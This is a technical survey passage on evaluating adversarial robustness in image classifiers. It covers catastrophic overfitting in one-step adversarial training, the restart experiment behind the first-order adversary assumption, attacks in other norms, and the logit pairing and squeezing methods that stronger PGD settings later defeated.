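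*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported that networks trained with FGSM classified 86% to 89% of FGSM images correctly, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. The paper calls this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step and can leave traces of that label in the image. It recommends testing with one-step attacks that don't use the label. But the least-likely-class attack doesn't use the label either, and training against it still produced the misleading gradients in the table.

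To address this, Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. This lowered Inception v3's highest error rate on transferred examples from 40.8% to 33.4%, but random-start attacks on the network itself worked about as well as before. They also trained a network against the random-start attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

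### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work after all, depending on small details. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
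| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The runs that ended at 0% were fairly robust for a while, but then, within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD collapsed while the network remained robust to FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. They detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy dropped.

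The bent network shows why the step size could matter. From a uniformly random start, a step of size ε lands in the dip 20% of the time, so training would regularly sample those errors and correct them. A step of size 2ε always ends at −0.5 or 0.5, outside the dip.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples had too little variety. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, blame training only on full-size perturbations, which leaves out smaller ones in the same direction. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly found that small perturbations, normally weaker than large ones, became stronger after the collapse, and suggested that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed points.

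Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell rapidly, much as in the bent network. One network, trained with FGSM at ε = 16/255, had 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy under FGSM was 77.0% at ε = 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, but under PGD it was 0% at both. The gradient-free attack SPSA reduced accuracy to 1%, so comparison with a gradient-free attack revealed the problem here, although it did not for the one-input network in the first section.

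### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst point in the ball if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore measured how much its direction varies. Their *gradient alignment* is the average, over images x and uniformly random perturbations η in the ball, of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

The average cosine between gradients equals 1 when the loss is linear within the ball and is close to 0 when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. With a single input, each cosine can only be 1 or −1. The flattened network scores 1, and the bent one scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 because its slope has the opposite sign in 30% of the ball.

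They followed FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, three curves changed together:

| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The one-step attack was therefore nearly as good as PGD for over 20 epochs, then became useless within about one epoch.

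They also questioned whether a random start helps by adding variety. When they forced PGD's training examples into the corners of the ball, where FGSM's always lie, the network kept 50.6% accuracy, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD. In their view, a random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, and the gradient is more reliable over short distances. For a step of 1.25ε, the average size matches that of plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start. The random start raised the largest ε at which FGSM training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was 0%.

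Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector. Such a filter amplifies faint noise, so a small random perturbation switches many ReLUs on and changes the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

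Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs, even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, ending with 69.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Alignment is also an average over random points, so it can miss a small region where the gradient changes direction. If the slope of a one-input network reverses in only 1% of the ball, its alignment is still 0.98.

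### Recent work on the cause

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) disputes the explanation suggested so far, that training bends the loss surface because this lowers the training loss. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

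Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, and the loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms along the same line. On this account, the weights drift to the degenerate solution without being driven there by the training loss, and the drift isn't corrected because the loss hardly changes.

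Drift is probably not the whole explanation. Accuracy under FGSM doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which would normally lower the loss. Pan's training used label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions and may have hidden part of such a gain. Pan also acknowledges that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent direction, which random noise alone would not produce.

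Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction. They propose that the network learns to recognize the class from a pattern in the perturbation, which resembles label leaking. When they penalized the component shared by perturbations of the same class, random-start FGSM training at ε = 16/255 ended with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0%. This supports their explanation, but the perturbation directions for different classes overlapped almost completely in collapsed networks, so any class-specific pattern must be a small part of the perturbation.

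Two papers describe changes that accompany the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM represents such gradients poorly because it moves every pixel equally, however small its slope. Replacing the FGSM step with one based on a different norm gave 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while the same recipe with FGSM collapsed in one of three runs. These findings help predict or prevent the collapse, but the changes they describe may not cause it.

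Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. Combined with a modified loss, training reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with no collapse in four runs. The remedy did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

### The training attack as a test

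One-step training can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with random-start FGSM and measured its robustness with an exact verifier at ε = 0.1. Its robust accuracy was 96.8%, close to the 97.5% it scored under PGD and slightly above the 96.7% of a network trained against PGD. The verifier was needed to establish this, because the network's resistance to FGSM could not have.

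Gomes's results show how badly that resistance can mislead. Two networks trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 came out as follows, beside one trained with PGD:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, no collapse | 33.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 27.5% |

Anyone choosing among them by FGSM accuracy would pick the only one with no robustness at all.

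As with the restarts on the ten-input network, the training attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness because the attack is likely to fail on vulnerable networks too. Here that is because training searches for weights that make its attack fail, and the attack fails both on robust networks and on vulnerable ones with a bent loss surface. Its failure therefore shows mainly that training met its stated objective.

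Training against a longer attack makes the degenerate solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger ε. Testing with a different attack from the one used in training is better, but that attack can be weak in the same way. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Ten-step PGD was also misleading in one of Pan's runs without the reset, where accuracy under it stayed high on the held-out images used to choose the final weights, although the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

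## The 100,000-restart experiment and the first-order adversary assumption

A network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack, so the natural remedy is to train against a stronger one. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues argued that no attack that relies on gradients is much stronger than PGD. Their argument is still the best case for treating a failed PGD attack as evidence of robustness, because they ran PGD a very large number of times and examined where it ended up.

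### The min-max problem

They describe robust training as a single optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its label, δ for a perturbation inside the ball, and E for the average over the data. The attacker's inner problem is to find the δ with the highest loss, and the trainer's outer problem is to choose weights that make even that loss low. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, almost no picture would have an adversarial example for any attack to find.

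That guarantee depends on the true inner maximum, but PGD-based adversarial training uses the loss at the point PGD returns instead. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that adjusting the weights to lower the loss at the worst δ, with that δ held fixed, also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. They respond that a local maximum is the true maximum over some part of the ball, so the theorem applies to that part. But this argument doesn't show that training lowers the loss in the rest of the ball.

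### PGD from 100,000 starting points

The loss surface of a neural network has many peaks, so PGD might easily stop at a low one. To test how good its maxima are, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, starting from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L∞ ball around each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD.

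For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, without outliers, but the runs reached different maxima. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seemed to contain a great many separate maxima with almost equal loss.

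The losses also clustered tightly on ordinary networks, but at much higher values. Tight clustering alone therefore suggests only that one PGD run finds roughly the same loss as many runs would, not that the network is robust.

### From clustered losses to practical security

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. PGD reaches about the same loss from any starting point, so more PGD runs won't find much higher maxima.
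2. Other attacks that use only gradients of the loss won't find much higher maxima either. This is the conjecture behind the *first-order adversary assumption*.
3. A network trained until PGD fails is therefore robust to all first-order attacks.
4. Nearly all large-scale optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, so this covers the attacks that people can actually carry out.

They compare this with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power.

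The results from the trained networks supported the argument. The MNIST network was trained at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images, 95.6% under FGSM, 91.8% under 100-step PGD, and 89.3% under the same PGD attack with 20 restarts. An ordinary network of the same design had only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. PGD with a margin loss was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy, and adversarial examples made on other networks left accuracy above 95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network also had to be large enough, because the smallest ones gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

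Step 2 is the weak point, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that their experiment "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value", and conclude only that first-order methods would have difficulty finding such maxima. That is a claim about what attackers can find, which is weaker than a claim of worst-case robustness. The paper still presents the approach as a route to "guaranteed" robustness, but that word is accurate only if every attacker uses first-order methods.

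### What 100,000 failures rule out

Suppose that a fraction p of the ball leads PGD to a much higher maximum. The chance that N random starts all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each random restart has probability p of landing in the basin of attraction of a much higher maximum, an evaluator who sees N failures can rule out values of p above about 3/N at 95% confidence, because a larger p would make N failures less than 5% likely. For 100,000 restarts, the basin of any such maximum probably covers less than 3 parts in 100,000 of the ball.

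The failure of all 100,000 restarts limits the size of the basin but doesn't rule out its existence. If the probability p that a random start lands in the basin is one in a million, all 100,000 starts will still miss it about 90% of the time, so their failure is only weak evidence that p is zero.

A region can also be wide and still fill only a small share of the ball's volume. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and a box that spans 98.7% of the ball's width in every pixel fills only 3 parts in 100,000 of the ball's volume. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, a box with the same share of the volume spans 99.7% of the width. The experiment therefore can't rule out a basin almost as wide as the ball.

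The ten-input network from the first section shows how closely a vulnerable network can match these observations. At ε = 0.5, each input can be on either side of the hill at 0.2, which gives 1,024 combinations, and only one contains an adversarial example. In the other 1,023, PGD stops at a margin of exactly 0.5 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.47, compared with a loss of 1.04 at the adversarial corner. To move between combinations, PGD would have to take an input over the hill, where the loss is lower.

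An evaluator who repeated the experiment on this network would have a 55% chance of getting the same loss in all 100,000 runs, even though the restarts would end at hundreds of widely separated maxima. If the network had 20 inputs instead of ten, the chance would be over 99.999%. Clustered losses therefore don't show that the maxima PGD misses have losses similar to those of the maxima it finds.

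Even if Mądry and colleagues picked their five MNIST images at random, finding no outliers in them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with outliers on up to 45% of the test set.

The conjecture could still be true. Trained networks may well differ from the ten-input example, and perhaps their high maxima usually have large basins. But that would be a separate fact about trained networks, and more restarts of the same attack cannot establish it.

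### A proof of convergence to a local maximum

The first theorem on how PGD behaves inside the ball supports part of the argument. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD, with high probability, quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss. With step size η, it takes on the order of 1/η² steps to come within a distance of order √η of the maximum. The proof shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball, so PGD soon reaches the surface, where no saddle point can trap it.

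The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The network has two layers, smooth activations instead of ReLUs, and a squared-error loss. The perturbation ball is small and measured in the L2 norm, or straight-line distance. The weights are random, as they are before training, so the theorem doesn't cover trained networks. The number of hidden units must grow like the number of inputs to the power 5/2. For MNIST, that is about 17 million, up to a constant factor.

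Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum, not necessarily the highest one. To justify trusting PGD, Deng and colleagues also rely on the restart experiment's observation that local maxima have similar losses. On the ten-input network, PGD reaches a local maximum on every run, but almost every run fails.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of an attack reveals more than its result. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and recorded every step of 20-step PGD on 3,000 images per network. Durgule trained two of the networks against PGD, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average losses rose along similar curves and ended only 0.052 apart, but their accuracies under PGD at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

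That contrast is less striking than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%). The study does show that PGD's path in a small ball is a poor guide to a larger one.

It also compared the gradient's direction from one step to the next. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the other network, which had higher accuracy at both radii. A smooth attack path is therefore not a measure of robustness. All these accuracies come from PGD with three restarts, so true robust accuracy could be lower.

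### Four years of attacks on the released networks

The conjecture in step 2 makes a prediction: other attacks should do little better than PGD. Mądry's group invited people to test it. In *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they published the design of a PGD-trained network, and later its weights, and listed the attacks that lowered its accuracy the most. This selection from the list is for attackers with full access to the network:

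| Attack | Date | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with more varied starting points | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

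By the time the group stopped accepting entries in May 2022, attackers had lowered accuracy to 1.62 percentage points below the result with 50 restarts of PGD. The test set has 10,000 images, so at least 162 of them had adversarial examples that the 50 restarts had missed. Such misses are unsurprising because, by the 3/N rule, 50 failed restarts only limit a basin's size to about 6% of the ball.

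The CIFAR-10 network held up about as well. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Ten restarts lowered this to 45.21%, and the best attack of August 2018 lowered it to 44.71%. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to lower it to 44.04%, 3 points below the starting figure. Restarts alone accounted for more than half of that drop.

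The prediction was nearly right for these two networks within the perturbation ball they were trained for. The later attacks are better evidence than the clustered loss values, because they used different loss functions, starting points and search methods, and so did not all search the same basins as PGD. But they were all searches, which can miss adversarial examples. Determining how many remain requires exact verification, which researchers have managed only on smaller networks.

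The MNIST results also suggest that gradients are a little less useful on MNIST networks than on CIFAR-10 networks, even inside the L∞ ball. AutoAttack's Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps changes that help, without using or estimating a gradient. It lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while each of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD stopped at 90.57%. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy almost 9 points higher than the better PGD version did. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks, and the Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of them and tied on the ninth. Gradient attacks could close most of the two-point gap with more restarts or better starting points, as the leaderboard shows.

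### The same network in other norms

A much larger failure appeared when people measured distance differently. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. An L∞ ball of radius 0.3 lets every pixel change a little, but an L2 ball of radius 1.5 lets a few pixels change completely, and the network was not trained on such changes.

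Mądry and colleagues ran PGD in the L2 norm on their MNIST network and found good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released network in more ways:

| Attack in the L2 norm | Accuracy at radius 1.5 | Median distance to an error |
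|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88% | 4.8 |
| PGD with slopes estimated from outputs | 88% | 3.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | 71% | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 37% | 1.4 |
| Best result from all attacks | 35% | 1.4 |

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks to the original until the network misclassifies it, then removes as many as it can. This attack needed to change only four pixels on the median image, compared with nine for an ordinary network.

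In the L2 norm too, the PGD-trained network was hardly better than an ordinary one, whose median distance was 1.1. This doesn't contradict its L∞ results, and nobody had trained it to resist L2 changes. PGD failed as a measuring tool, since it overstated the median distance more than threefold. Estimating the slopes from the network's outputs didn't help much either, for the same reason SPSA fails on the one-input network.

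Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained the failure by training a network of the same design and looking at its first layer. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that their networks used only three of the 32 filters in this layer, and that each of the three just compared single pixels with a threshold. Such a filter computes

z = ReLU( α(x − ε) )

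for a pixel value x and some positive α. Most pixels in an MNIST image are zero. A change of at most ε can't lift them over the threshold, so the filter removes the perturbation completely. In the L∞ ball this is real robustness, and the gradient is correctly zero for those pixels.

An L2 attack can raise a pixel well past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there. Suppose the margin is 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.3) for a single pixel that starts at zero. The margin stays at 1 up to x = 0.3 and reaches zero at x = 0.55, but the gradient at the start is zero, so it gives PGD no direction to move in. This is a one-step version of the earlier staircase, and here training produced it unintentionally.

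Random restarts do little against thresholding. A random point in an L2 ball of radius 1.5 spreads its change over all 784 pixels, so a typical pixel moves by about 0.05. Fewer than one start in 100,000 would lift even one dark pixel past the 0.3 threshold, so hardly any run would cross a threshold if an evaluator repeated the whole restart experiment in this norm. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it starts from an image that the model already misclassifies.

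However, a better gradient attack can succeed here. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced FAB, which uses the gradients of the raw scores to estimate where the boundary lies and jumps there. After crossing, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image and repeats. On an L∞-trained MNIST network, FAB found many L1 and L2 adversarial examples that PGD missed. Croce and Hein credit this to FAB's use of the gradient's direction rather than its size. It probably also helps that FAB can leave the ball during the search and so get past a threshold.

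On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each tested at five radii per norm, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy up to 64.8 points higher than the best attack did in L2, and up to 74 points higher in L1. FAB with 100 restarts was never more than 1.6 points behind the best attack in either norm. Since FAB also uses only first-order information, the conjecture that PGD is about as good as any first-order attack fails in these norms, although it held up well in L∞.

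### Training against PGD in several norms

Tramèr and Boneh then trained MNIST networks against gradient attacks in three norms at once: L∞ at 0.3, L1 at 10 and L2 at 2. If step 3 of the argument were right, the networks should have been robust in each norm. But they learned to resist L∞ attacks by using thresholds, which again hid the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks need. Accuracy fell to about 52% when the evaluation included gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise found that networks trained this way resisted first-order attacks reasonably well but could still be vulnerable to the Pointwise and Boundary Attacks.

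Until then, researchers had mostly blamed gradient masking in adversarial training on weak one-step attacks, but here it came from training against strong attacks with many steps. Networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks alone seemed truly robust to them, but Tramèr and Boneh noticed that the network trained only against L∞ attacks had a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than these networks did. As with FGSM training, the min-max objective used an attack in place of the true maximum, so a network could reach a lower loss by masking its gradients than by being robust. The L1 and L2 networks were robust because training had stopped at a solution with a higher loss.

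## Logit squeezing and logit pairing: robust until the attack was restarted

On the PGD-trained MNIST network that Mądry's group released, 50 restarts lowered accuracy by only about three points. But restarts can also show that a network that seemed robust has almost no robustness. In 2018, researchers at Google proposed training methods that took little compute and produced networks that resisted PGD fairly well. Later that year, another group overcame nearly all of that resistance by changing PGD's settings and running it again from new starting points.

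### Three penalties on a network's scores

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the logits, a network's raw class scores, to the training loss. They tried three versions. For a batch of m images, with f(x) for the logits of image x, the penalties are:

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | λ · (2/m) Σ D( f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ) ), summed over m/2 random pairs of training images |
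| Logit squeezing | β · ‖f(X)‖, the overall size of the logits in the batch |
| Adversarial logit pairing | λ · (1/m) Σ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) ), where x̃ᵢ is an adversarial version of xᵢ made with PGD |

D grows with the squared differences between two sets of logits, and λ and β set the strength of the penalty. The formula for squeezing comes from a follow-up study, *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019).

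Adversarial logit pairing extends adversarial training by also penalizing differences between the network's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. Kannan and colleagues first tried clean logit pairing as a control experiment, applying the same penalty to random pairs of images, mostly of different classes, to see what it did without adversarial examples. To their surprise, it worked well by itself. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalizing the size of the logits directly, which is called logit squeezing. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing both add random noise to the training images, and neither needs an attack during training, so they take hardly more computation than ordinary training.

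On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 96.4% for adversarial logit pairing. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%, but none of the attacks took more than ten steps. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had not certified robustness and that later attacks might succeed.

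Shafahi and colleagues offered a reason why small logits might help. If the logits z were linear in the pixels, the smallest L∞ change that moves an image from class y to class k would be

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

that is, the gap between the two scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their slopes. Squeezing combined with noise made the slopes much smaller, which raised this estimate. But the same kind of extrapolation overstated the boundary distance of the one-input network in the first section.

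A network can also reduce all three penalties without becoming robust, by scaling down its logits. When Shafahi and colleagues squeezed an MNIST network's logits without adding noise, its accuracy under PGD was 0%.

### 10,000 restarts on MNIST

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three methods. Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks for the two methods that need less computation, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They first ran PGD with its usual MNIST settings, 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point. Then they ran it with 200 steps of about 0.2, both in a single run and with 10,000 restarts, and counted an image as correct only if the network still classified it correctly after every run. The figures are for 1,000 random test images at ε = 0.3.

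| Network | No attack | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | Same, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

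Under the usual attack, the squeezed network looked about three quarters as robust as the adversarially trained one. The new step settings lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by 31.6 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the squeezed network's obscurity to the usual attack was at least 65.6 points.

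Adding logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, but under the stronger attack, with 10,000 restarts, the network with pairing was 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the one without.

Even 10,000 restarts probably missed some adversarial examples. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random search of that name, reports the results of a single run on the same two networks. The run used at most 20,000 queries per image, whereas the restarted PGD had computed up to two million gradients per image. It reduced accuracy to 6.1% with clean logit pairing and 2.6% with logit squeezing.

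### Step size and starting points

A network with one input shows how the settings can matter this much. Let the original input be x = 0, let ε = 0.3, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1 − 2x + 6·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 14·ReLU(x − 0.15)

The margin falls to 0.8 at x = 0.1, climbs back to 1 at 0.15, then drops steeply and reaches zero at 0.25. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.1 after ten steps and is still moving back and forth around that point after 1,000. With steps of 0.2, PGD lands at 0.2, past the bump, and its next step takes it to an error at 0.3. From uniformly random starting points, small steps succeed 25% of the time and large steps 75%.

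Large steps are not always better. In the bent network from the section on one-step training, a long step jumped over the errors. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend searching over many combinations of step size and number of steps, as well as restarting. When they did this for the squeezed MNIST network, they found that the usual settings were a poor choice.

They also plotted the loss on flat slices through the ball around an image. The slices for clean logit pairing showed many separate peaks, any of which could trap an attack.

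To see how much the starting point mattered, they recorded the final loss of all 10,000 restarts on individual MNIST images, again for clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above that value, the network must be wrong, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a higher probability. On some images, only a few starting points produced a loss above 2.3. In the 100,000-restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, the final losses for each image were close together. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on an image, there is a 98% chance that 20 restarts will all fail, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that 10,000 will.

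### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used ε = 16/255 for both, twice the usual radius for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all.

| Data | Network | 10 steps | 400 larger steps | Same, 100 restarts |
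|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
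| | Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Logit squeezing ranked first on CIFAR-10 under the ten-step attack, and the released network ranked first on Tiny ImageNet. Under stronger attacks, both were much less accurate than networks trained with plain adversarial training. On these two datasets, most of the drop in accuracy came from running the attack for more steps, whereas on MNIST, restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy at least as much as the extra steps did.

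Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had already attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues released for the full ImageNet. Starting from the released evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but the network was hardly more robust at this radius. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% and the 27.9% are therefore accuracies of different networks.

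### Why SPSA did poorly too

Uesato and colleagues had used the gradient-free attack SPSA to expose defenses with useless gradients. Each step of SPSA works as follows:

1. Draw many random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. For each v, evaluate the attack's loss F on both sides of the current point and compute v · ( F(x + δv) − F(x − δv) ) / 2δ.
3. Average the results, move in the direction that makes an error more likely, and return to the ball if necessary.

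For small δ, the fraction in the second line is close to the slope of F along v, so multiplying it by v and averaging over many random vectors recovers the ordinary gradient. SPSA can therefore replace a missing gradient, for instance one hidden by a staircase function whose steps are narrower than δ. On the logit-squeezed networks, the gradients exist, but following them often leads to a peak that is too low. SPSA estimates roughly the same slopes, so it tends to stop at the same peaks.

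Uesato and colleagues had hoped SPSA would do better, because its randomness has been proven to let it find the global optimum under certain conditions. They acknowledged that those conditions don't hold exactly for neural networks. Mosbach and colleagues also used batches of 8,192 on MNIST, and averaging that many samples probably removed much of the randomness that could have moved the attack off a poor local maximum.

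Other gradient-free attacks gave very different results on the same two MNIST networks. The figures for all but SPSA come from *Square Attack*:

| Gradient-free attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| Square Attack | 6.1% | 2.6% |

An evaluator who used SignHunter as the independent check would have found nearly the same accuracy as with the default PGD attack, and could easily have mistaken this agreement for confirmation that the model was robust.

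### Adversarial logit pairing on MNIST

Of the three methods, only adversarial logit pairing remained fairly robust. With only unaltered images in the main part of the loss, it still had 88.9% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 restarts, slightly more than adversarial training. When half of the images in the main loss were adversarial, pairing raised the final accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%, the highest in the study. With 1,000 test images, a difference of one or two points is not much more than sampling error, but the method clearly did not collapse like the two that need less computation. It also did better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

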